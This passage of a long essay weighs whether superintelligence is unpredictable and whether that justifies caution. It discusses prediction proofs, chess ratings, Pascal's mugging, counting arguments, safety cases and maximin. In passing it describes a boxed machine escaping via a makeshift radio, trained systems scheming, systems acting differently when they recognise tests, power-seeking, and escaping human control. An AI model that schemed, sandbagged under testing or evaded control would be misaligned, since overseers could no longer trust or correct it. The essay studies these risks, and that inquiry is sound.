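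2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the machine would do.
3. Someone who makes the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in line 1 is false.

Line 3 measures intelligence by decisions alone, much as Chalmers measures it by behaviour, and few believers in superintelligence would object to that. The proof's weakness is that line 3 follows only if line 1 assumes the person correctly predicts every decision that matters. An amateur who correctly guesses 36 of a grandmaster's 40 moves is still the weaker player if the other four moves win the game. The contradiction therefore arises only for a perfect predictor, and the proof shows only that no person is one. People might still predict 999 decisions in a thousand.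 Yampolskiy accepts this, and allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

Line 2 also assumes that the person makes the predictions unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, includes the condition "without machine aid" in the chess version of the argument. A reader of the entry objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is possible in principle, but if a program examines a billion positions before it moves, a person checking one position a second would need about 32 years to predict a single move.

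Someone with a second copy of the machine can predict its move more easily, by running the copy on the same position. This doesn't make him any better at chess. The proof doesn't rule this out, unless the person and the copy count as a single predictor. But the copy must receive exactly the same inputs as the original, which is simple in chess and close to impossible for a system that deals with the outside world.

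Yampolskiy also cites two general results about computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some particular way. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. These results are good reasons to be modest about prediction, but they have little to do with superintelligence, since they apply equally to short, simple programs. They also don't rule out proofs about particular programs. Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable if one follows only their large-scale pattern.

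### Where the proof does not apply

People can predict some of what a superintelligence does, even single moves, though many take the proof to mean that nobody can predict any of it. Hutter's perfect tic-tac-toe player is an example. If the opponent has two in a row and the third square is open, the player will block that square unless it can win at once. Anyone who knows the game can predict this, however intelligent the player is.

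The example doesn't refute Yampolskiy's narrower conclusion, because people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly too, so the machine isn't smarter than they are at that game. Arbital's contributors restrict the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that the domain has to be "rich", in the sense that more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a player can explore all of it. A problem with one good answer hidden among countless equally bad ones isn't rich either, since extra intelligence might not help anyone find it.

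Confining a machine to simple tasks may not keep it predictable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a game of tic-tac-toe takes place in the real world. A machine that found a way to turn its circuits into a radio transmitter might reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Predicting that the machine will block its opponent's third square assumes that it can only place marks on the board.

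The same entry warns against reversing the argument, because an unexpected action is weak evidence that a system is more intelligent than its observers. A program can surprise people because it searches among options they rarely consider, even if it is less competent than they are. Many anecdotes about surprising AI behavior fit this description.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, provides a version of the argument that works by degrees. Such an agent tries to choose the plan with the highest value. The value *v* of a situation *s* is

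*v*(*s*) = E[*R* + *γv*(*s′*)]

where *R* is the reward from the next step, *s′* is the situation that follows, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. An agent that plans ahead needs a model of the world to work out that average. More capable agents have better models, so anyone who wants to predict their choices has to keep up with a better model. According to this argument, prediction gets harder with each improvement and becomes impossible once the agent's model is good enough.

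This improves on the original proof because it doesn't need a perfect predictor or a sudden jump to superintelligence. But a better model also contains fewer mistakes, and mistakes can be very hard to predict. A strong pupil asked for 17 × 24 will answer 408, but it's hard to guess which wrong answer a weak pupil will give. Greater capability makes an agent harder to predict only where the predictor doesn't already know the best thing to do. Those are probably the cases that matter most with a superintelligence.

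### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between what an observer believed before an event and what they believe after it. If *P*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the event and *Q*(*h*) is its probability after, the surprise is the sum over all hypotheses of *Q*(*h*) × log₂(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)). Surprise is measured in bits, and learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit.

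In a chess position, the hypotheses are the possible moves. An observer who considers four moves equally likely gives each a probability of 0.25. When the player makes one of them, its probability rises to 1, and the surprise is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If the move was an obvious recapture to which the observer had given a probability of 0.9, the surprise is only about 0.15 bits.

This lets us say how unpredictable a system is for a particular observer, not just whether it is predictable. If the observer overlooks a possibility and so gives it a probability of zero, the surprise is infinite when it happens. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) argued that we are in this position with a superintelligence, because it would use concepts we cannot form. A forecaster can limit the surprise to about 6.6 bits by reserving a 1% probability for "something I haven't thought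 of", but this doesn't identify what that something is.

Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The rule doesn't hold even for actions. An opponent who picks among the same four moves by drawing lots also produces 2 bits of surprise on every turn, and needs no intelligence to do it. A larger difference in intelligence can also reduce surprise about outcomes.

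### Moves and results in chess

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than they are. They could easily predict that it would beat them, even though they couldn't predict its moves.

Chess ratings show how much the two kinds of prediction can differ. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or 1/1.01, which is about 0.99.

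Suppose the weaker player can narrow the engine's choice to four equally likely moves on each of 40 turns. Each turn leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the whole game leaves 80 bits, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ equally likely sequences of engine moves. If the expected score is treated as a chance of winning, uncertainty about the result is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits, so the player is about a thousand times more uncertain about the moves than about who will win.

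The result also becomes more certain as the engine gets stronger. Again ignoring draws, the uncertainty about who will win is one bit between equal players, 0.44 bits with a gap of 400 points, and 0.08 bits with a gap of 800.

This may seem paradoxical, because the moves determine the result. Anyone who could work through every line of play could derive beliefs about the result from beliefs about the moves. *Vingean uncertainty* explains the puzzle with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The observer therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

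In the example with four moves, suppose one move is the strongest and the observer can't tell which. The engine plays it on all 40 turns, while RandomBlue plays it on about ten. A surprising move from the engine is therefore probably a good move whose point the observer has missed, but a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Confidence in the result therefore comes from a belief about the player's competence. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same comparison between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a weaker player called Mr. G. Someone guessing either man's next move can only choose the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he expects Kasparov to reach a better final position.

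That expectation covers only who will win, not which pieces will be left or how many the winner will have given up. Losing pieces doesn't matter in chess if you win, but elsewhere side effects can matter more than the goal. Someone could correctly predict that a machine will cure a disease without predicting what it will do to patients in the process. Yampolskiy argues that most ways to reach any desirable state of the world are unsafe.

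In chess, the more skilled player also wins unusually often, because both players see the whole board and there are no dice. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* mentions two critics, Anderson and Lawrence, who think the complexity of the environment limits prediction and therefore intelligence. If a coin toss decided half of all chess games, a player with an 800-point advantage would score about 0.75 instead of 0.99, and uncertainty about the winner would rise to 0.82 bits. A superintelligence would presumably try to avoid depending on chance, but nobody knows how often it could. If Anderson and Lawrence are right, its victories would be harder to foresee than a chess engine's, and it would be less powerful than its admirers and critics expect.

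### Whether the goal can be known

The chess answer works only because people know that the engine is playing to win. A strong program can also play a variant of chess in which each player tries to lose all their pieces. Suppose the engine achieves its goal 99% of the time, and an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that it is playing to win and a 10% chance that it is playing to lose. The chance that it wins is then about 89%, and uncertainty about the result is 0.49 bits, compared with 0.08 if the observer knew it was playing to win. Making the engine stronger doesn't help, because a stronger engine that is playing to lose will lose more reliably.

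In his 1998 comment "Singularity and Predictability", which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom was fairly hopeful that people could predict a superintelligence's goals. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, so they should be able to influence what those systems value. The systems could then use advanced technology to reshape the world according to those values. Predicting the world after the singularity would therefore mainly require working out which values the creators are likely to have. Bostrom acknowledged that a system might end up with unintended values, but thought this would take a serious mistake.

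That is a reasonable view of a machine whose designers write its goal into the program, as Deep Blue's programmers more or less did. Developers of current AI systems mostly train them instead, adjusting a system until it performs well on many examples. The system may learn the goal they had in mind, or something else that produces the same behaviour on those examples. A serious mistake in Bostrom's sense could then happen without anyone noticing.

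According to the second part of the reinforcement-learning argument, people who can't predict a capable agent's actions can't get around the problem by predicting its goals, because its values are also hard to predict. The value the agent assigns to a situation depends on what it expects to happen next, and it bases that expectation on a better model of the world than people have.

This step confuses an agent's goal with its estimates. In the equation above, the closest thing to a goal is the reward, *R*, while *v* is the agent's estimate of how much reward it can expect from a given position. As a chess engine improves, its estimates become harder for people to reproduce, but its goal of winning stays just as simple. So a superior model doesn't by itself make a goal unknowable. Nobody has a trained system's goal in writing, though, so observers have to infer it from the system's training,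 internal workings or behaviour in tests. All of these can mislead. For instance, a system intelligent enough to recognise a test might behave differently during it.

A related but stronger argument is that observers need to know a machine's goal more exactly as its capability rises, whether or not the goal becomes harder to find out. People often give a machine a goal that stands in for what they want, such as raising profits when they want a well-run company. A weak system that pursues profits will usually do some good, because the easiest ways to raise them include serving customers better. A very capable system may find ways to raise profits that harm customers, and it has more of these ways available as its capability grows. An error in the goal that hardly matters in a weak system can therefore dominate the outcome in a strong one.

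Observers can still infer some things about a machine without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a large alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Engineers could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Such inferences are possible because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as energy, materials and continued operation. Yampolskiy also relies on this idea. He concludes that final goals can be completely arbitrary but that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, which he thinks reduce to a single drive to become as intelligent as possible. He offers little support for this prediction, which is remarkably confident for a paper about unpredictability.

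### The symposium of 1998

The event-horizon claim about society received its most thorough early examination in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, including Bostrom. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list in September.

Bostrom distinguished the arrival of superintelligence from the claim that nobody can foresee what comes after it, and was "not at all sure" that this claim would hold. He predicted that a superintelligence would probably start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several independent competing agents, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that for each plausible set of values, some state of the world contains as much as possible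 of what those values favour, so the future would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of such states.

The last of these is less informative than it looks, because it lists values that might win without giving a way to tell which will. Even if we knew the values, Bostrom conceded, it might be hard to compute what the best possible arrangement looks like, for example in a universe designed to contain as much pleasure as possible. The colonisation forecast is more definite, but it also depends on the system's goals, because it assumes that the system wants resources from far away.

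In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) objected to the picture of a mind as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He argued that computer science, psychology and philosophy already have concepts for describing a "zoo" of possible minds, with their strengths and weaknesses. People could use these concepts to ask which kinds someone would want to build and which would survive in competition. He expected foresight to fade gradually into a fog of possibilities, as it usually does. His case rests on the belief that the important concepts are within human reach, and he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and reasoning had perhaps seduced him into it.

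Arbital's comparison with 11th-century builders counts somewhat against him. The builders would have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they lacked the physics to see why it would work. However, they could have learned the physics, as people since have, and even without it they could have understood the forecast that the house would be cool.

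Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in the discussion, accepted the insect comparison but argued that people might still foresee some simple aspects of how superintelligences behave without grasping their thoughts. A butterfly understands nothing about human life, but it correctly treats people as large animals to avoid. Lice, ants and cockroaches have prospered alongside humanity with equally crude models.

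Finney showed that beings can partly predict others far more intelligent than themselves, but his example is less reassuring than he made it sound. The butterfly's rule works against a child with a net but not against a developer who plans to build a car park on the meadow, and losing the meadow is worse for the butterflies.

### Which constraints would still hold

The firmest forecasts rest on physics. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators whom Yampolskiy quotes, called it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant machines. He proposed to start by excluding what the laws of nature forbid. If nothing can travel faster than light, no probe launched from Earth will reach a star 100 light years away in less than a century, whoever designs it. Physicists can still discover more limits on what a superintelligence could do.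 In 1982, for example, they used only facts available since the 1920s to prove that no device can make perfect copies of unknown quantum states.

Such forecasts leave a great deal open, since a world in which everyone is rich and a world in which everyone is dead are both consistent with the speed of light. Nielsen doubted that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, and pointed out that these are already difficult to forecast today. The politics of the last century was surprising without a superintelligence, so to make the event-horizon claim interesting, its defenders have to show that forecasting would become much worse than it already is.

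Competition constrains behaviour more closely. If several firms can run equally good machines for a dollar an hour, none can easily charge ten, however strange the machines' thoughts are. But this requires rivals of roughly equal power, which a single dominant system would not have, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be multiple independent agents. Forecasts based on competition therefore depend on how fast the first system pulls ahead, which is the unsettled question about intelligence explosions.

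Even a system without rivals has instrumental needs. Whatever its goal, it will need energy and hardware, so a forecaster can expect it to secure a supply of both and protect it. How much it will take depends on the goal. A machine built to prove one theorem may need only a data centre, while one built to make as many park benches as possible, Bostrom's deliberately silly example, could use any amount of matter. The need for resources gives some reason to expect conflict with people, but a forecaster who doesn't know the goal can't tell how severe the conflict would be.

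Bostrom later took much the same view of forecasting in general. In *The Future of Humanity*, he calls predictions about technology and society notoriously unreliable but rejects the proposal to do without them as misguided. The forecasts people can make about smarter machines are mostly conditional, such as "if there are several competing systems, expect low prices". They can be useful for planning but will disappoint someone who wants to know what life will be like in 2060.

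### How much of the claim is left

In its strong form, the event-horizon claim holds that people can know nothing about the world after superintelligence. Yampolskiy's proof does not support this, because it covers only exact prediction of actions, and both chess and physics show that other kinds of knowledge remain possible. In 1998, Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more moderate view of superhuman minds plausible. Hanson (1998) reported in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally. Hanson wrote that Vinge still liked to use the word, but had also offered the milder description "qualitatively less understandable", which Hanson found hard to object to.

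Their remaining disagreement was about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further progress could produce a world we can hardly imagine. Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson wanted an argument for that but didn't get one that satisfied him. Vinge replied that his claim said nothing about what form the later world would take, and Hanson gave up, complaining that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

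Hanson's complaint is a fair comment on the debate, but the weak claim is not trivial. In any rich domain, people without machine help will be unable to list a superintelligence's actions in advance, and they may not recognise a successful plan when they see one. Its builders would have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system would do. They could do so with good reason if they knew its goal and had grounds to trust its competence, as Deep Blue's programmers did. If they were unsure of the goal, they could not predict the outcome by watching a few moves or reading a plan that looked sensible.

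## Unpredictability as a reason for caution

Unpredictability of any kind is a reason for caution about building a superintelligence only when combined with a premise that connects ignorance with harm. People often conclude that they should be careful because they can't tell what a superintelligence would do, but ignorance alone doesn't support that conclusion. Nobody can predict which song will top the charts next year or what a newborn child will do for a living, and nobody thinks people should stop writing songs or having children for that reason.

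Writers often supply the premise without saying that it is one. In *Losing the Future*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to an industry that leaves humanity in "very serious uncertainty" about whether any life or happiness will ever exist again. Their objection depends on what is uncertain, since a songwriter also creates uncertainty, though not about the survival of life or happiness.

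Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is likely, only that the risk is unclear and so nobody can discount it. The three law professors appeal to the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental regulation. On their account, when serious and irreversible harm is possible, states should not put off preventive measures merely because the science is unsettled. They argue that this already obliges states to regulate AI under international law, though they concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. One can defend the principle from at least four premises:

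- Nobody can undo extinction, so it pays to wait if waiting would teach us something.
- Few of the possible outcomes are good for people.
- Whoever imposes a risk on others must first show that it is acceptably small.
- When nobody can defend a probability, people should choose the option whose worst case is least bad.

### Waiting to learn

The argument from irreversibility comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied developments that permanently destroy a natural area. It found that a developer who may learn more later has an extra reason to wait. Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

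Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 20, but there is a 10% chance that the valley it floods contains something worth 100. Building now is worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. If surveyors could find out for certain what the valley contains, and the delay cost 1, the developer could wait a year and build only in the 90% of cases where the valley is ordinary. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 on average, so the developer should wait, even though building now is better than never building.

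Applied to superintelligence, the argument assumes that a disastrous launch would be permanent, that people who delay can still launch later, and that they will learn something while waiting that could change their decision. The last assumption fits badly with the strong event-horizon claim, because if no amount of study could make a superintelligence more predictable, the argument would give no reason to wait. It suits someone who thinks superintelligence is unpredictable now but will become more predictable.

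The main objection is that if everyone stopped building AI systems, much of the learning about how they fail would stop too. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not the development went ahead. That assumption is reasonable for a valley, which biologists can survey while leaving it alone, but researchers learn how AI systems fail largely by building and testing them.

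The usual reply is to delay only irreversible steps. Researchers could go on studying weaker systems, or build a powerful one and test it thoroughly before releasing it. This is a good reply as long as the system can't do permanent damage during testing, which gets harder to guarantee as systems become more capable.

### How much a delay has to achieve

Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the delay, and *r* the share of that risk that the delay removes. The delay then prevents 1,000 × *r* × *p* units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if *p* is greater than 1/(1,000 × *r*).

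The threshold is 0.2% if the delay removes half the risk, and 10% if it removes only a hundredth of the risk.

| Probability of catastrophe | Average saving if delay removes half the risk | Average saving if delay removes 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 50 | 1 |
| 20% | 100 | 2 |

The loss from the delay is 1 in every case. Someone who puts the probability at 0.01% should reject the delay in both columns, and someone who puts it at 20% should accept it in both. Between 0.2% and 10%, the answer depends on what the delay achieves. Two people who agree on 1% can reasonably disagree about the delay if one expects it to produce a way of checking a machine's goals and the other expects it to achieve little.

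Public argument tends to be about *p*, but halving *r* changes the result exactly as much as halving *p*. *r* can also be negative, because a delay raises the risk if careful developers stop and careless ones continue. In that case, no estimate of *p* can justify the delay.

### The risks of delay

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that people who favour precaution consider only some of the risks. *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) argues that there are risks on all sides of any social choice. A regulator who tried to guard against all of them would have to forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". A ban on superintelligence also carries risks, since it could leave people exposed to diseases, wars and engineered pandemics that a superintelligence might have prevented.

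Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to quantify this. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease.

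In his simplest model, people now alive can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is roughly how long people would live if their risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

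The 97% also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and few advocates of caution consider only those two options. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5% risk of death each year. If launching today carries a 20% risk, then in his simple model waiting another year is worth it only if it lowers that risk by about two percentage points. He finds that very fast safety progress favours launching early because a short wait is enough, and that very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

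These results count only the interests of people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction becomes a far greater loss, while a delay of some years matters little to them. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best from that point of view. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum discussion of the paper, he says that he doesn't endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of the right one. In *Full speed ahead*, a critical response, Haggstrom calls the push for faster AI development abhorrent under present circumstances. He was 58 and hoped to reach 65, so he is one of the people whose interests the model counts, and even the narrower view doesn't guarantee agreement.

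Sunstein's objection succeeds against a rule that forbids every risky action, but not against comparing the risks of delay with the risks that delay removes. It does mean that "1 unit" may be too low a figure for the risks of delay.

### Pascal's mugging

The comparison is awkward because the threshold falls as the possible loss grows, which would let anyone who could describe a large enough disaster dictate policy. If a catastrophe caused a loss of a billion billion units instead of 1,000, and delay halved the risk, a probability of one in 500 million billion would be enough to justify the delay.

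Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers a trade for Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and the wallet is worth only one. Pascal always maximises expected value, so he hands it over.

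Most people think Pascal made a mistake, though they disagree about what it is. If advocates of caution about AI reason as he does, we should distrust their conclusion too.

The common reply to comparisons with Pascal's wager is that the probabilities in AI risk are much higher. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked for the chance of human extinction within a decade, gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. The post's author is more sceptical and would say perhaps 1% if forced to pick a number. Even 1% is an ordinary probability, about the chance that a person has red hair. The thresholds of 0.2% and 10% in the delay example are also ordinary, and neither requires an astronomical loss.

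However, a high risk of catastrophe isn't enough to escape the problem. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that what matters is the chance that a given action makes the difference, which is *r* × *p* in the notation above. If the risk is 10% and a donor's cheque removes a billionth of it, the chance that the cheque prevents a catastrophe is one in 10 billion. The reply works much better for a group of governments deciding on a pause, because they could remove a much larger share of the risk.

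Acting on a small probability isn't always foolish. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* cites a rough estimate that a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters. With 10 million voters, that is between one in 10 million and one in a million. People still vote, and astronomers look for asteroids that will probably never hit us. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* (2012) compares voting with existential risk in its title. Nobody has shown where the line falls between reasonable small chances and Pascal's muggings.

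According to a comment on the first of these posts, people who complain of a Pascalian argument often mean a different improbable claim, that the future will contain septillions of people whose lives depend on what we do now. This claim is even less probable if extinction is likely. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger with no magical powers uses this kind of reasoning to get a free pint in a pub. The fair response is to leave these future people out of the argument, since a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would justify a good deal of caution.

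### Few good outcomes

None of this shows how likely a catastrophe is. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the classic argument that a future shaped by the wrong goals would almost certainly be bad. He argues that people value many different things, and that a future missing just one of them could be worthless. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might have all the feelings of discovery and friendship without discovering anything or having any friends.

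Evolution gave people these values by a peculiar route, so Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect them in a machine unless somebody puts them there. If a superintelligence will also get what it aims at, then most of the goals it could have lead to a future that people would hate or wouldn't live to see. Not knowing which goal it will have is then alarming, like eating from a basket of unknown mushrooms when most of them are poisonous.

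Like any prediction of ruin, this argument is incompatible with the strong event-horizon claim.

The main objection is that even if most possible goals are bad, we can't conclude that a bad goal is likely without knowing how the goal is chosen. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope make this objection to a closely related argument, which holds that trained AI systems will probably scheme because far more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. Scheming here means behaving well in training while secretly pursuing other ends.

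They answer with a parody about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums. The number of ways to fill in all the answers while getting those 992 right is more than 430 million digits long, and almost all of them give nonsense on the remaining sums. Counting would therefore lead us to expect nonsense from the trained network, but networks trained this way generalise to sums they haven't seen, because training doesn't pick at random among these possibilities.

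Counting also gives different answers depending on what one counts. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. We have no basis for choosing one of these methods over the others, or for choosing how to spread probability over the goals of a future machine.

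A commenter replied that under nearly every way of dividing up the possible goals, only a small share are good for people, unless one builds in human values from the start. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to the evolution of animals. Hardly any of the possible DNA strings that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably as evolution produces legs.

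Counting can still support a modest conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, people shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that their own agent won't. The forum post also accepts that counting provides some evidence. This may be enough to justify caution if delay would remove half the risk, because going ahead would then require more than 99.8% confidence that there will be no catastrophe. It may not be enough if delay would remove only a hundredth of the risk, because the required confidence would then fall to 90%.

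### The burden of proof

If nobody can establish how dangerous an AI system is, whether it can be launched depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) think it should be the developers, because their companies impose a risk on people outside them. Companies that do this in other dangerous industries must show that the risk is below a set limit, and Wasil and colleagues see good reason to apply the same rule to advanced AI. Designers of nuclear reactors in the United States, for example, must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. Purely as an illustration, the paper suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

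Unpredictability is a reason for caution because makers can't vouch for a system they don't understand. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had eroded seals in the rockets on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for, but managers were reassured because those flights had landed safely. Feynman replied that when equipment behaves in unexpected ways, earlier safe landings don't guarantee that the next flight will be safe.

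The obvious objection is that no developer could meet the standard, so it would amount to a ban. The proposed evidence covers how a system behaves, what goes on inside it, and how its makers trained it. Some systems can already recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not show how they would act otherwise. Wasil and colleagues also wrote in 2024 that research on the internal workings of AI systems had not yet found anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

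Some defenders will accept that, since nobody would switch on a reactor that its engineers couldn't show to be safe. A more practical reply is to raise the standard as systems become more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers first write out the safety arguments their documents already imply, and commit to deploying future generations only after their safety cases pass internal review. This is achievable, but it leaves developers to judge their own safety cases.

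The limit of 1 in 100,000 is also far stricter than the delay calculation would support. If delay removes half the risk, a developer should wait at that level only if catastrophe is at least 200,000 times as bad as the delay. For extinction, that may well be true. But a version of Sunstein's objection applies here too, because people who will die of cancer during the delay didn't consent to that risk either. Putting the whole burden on the developer requires believing that creating a new danger is worse than failing to remove an old one. Many people believe this, but it is a moral conviction that uncertainty about machines cannot establish.

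### The least bad worst case

Deep uncertainty is a state in which nobody can defend a single probability for an outcome. Weisbach (2015) notes in *Introduction* that it is also called ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. One way to choose in this state is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either bring you $100 or get you shot. Option B will bring you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, B seems clearly better. Gardiner takes his justification from John Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable when three conditions hold together:

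- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about what they might gain above the level that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have results that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so that nobody has to take precautions against wizards. That also keeps out Pascal's mugger.

For superintelligence, the second condition is the doubtful one. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Maximin is trivial when caution requires almost no sacrifice, but it can be ruinous when the sacrifice is large. He imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many terrible but less severe dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything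 it had on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the other dangers.

In *Maximin*, an essay the 2024 article draws on, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea in general but allows that it can be attractive in four kinds of case, including those in which observers can't assign probabilities. He recommends deciding whether to follow the rule by asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out at 10 or −5 and another at 15 or −6. Maximin selects the first, but that is sensible only if the drop from −5 to −6 matters a great deal, for instance if it means death. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable where a genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if people end up taking too many precautions.

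Another difficulty is that strict maximin implies we should *not* delay in the delay example. Delay halves the risk of catastrophe but doesn't eliminate it, so the worst result of delaying is that the catastrophe happens anyway, a loss of 1,001. The worst result of going ahead is a loss of 1,000. Maximin compares only these worst cases, regardless of how likely they are. It therefore supports only measures that rule the catastrophe out altogether, such as a permanent ban that everyone obeys. Even then, if the world could end in some other way that a superintelligence would have prevented, the ban has an equally bad worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

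### Ellsberg's urns

A more usable rule is to judge each option by the worst *probability* one can't rule out, instead of the worst outcome. People have long disputed whether it is rational to choose this way, and the economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the dispute in 1961 with a thought experiment about urns.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball and can win $100.

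| Bet | You win if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose A over B, and most choose D over C. Each choice seems sensible, but no single probability for black can explain both. Preferring A to B implies that black has a chance below 1/3, while preferring D to C implies a chance above 1/3. People seem to want known odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion.

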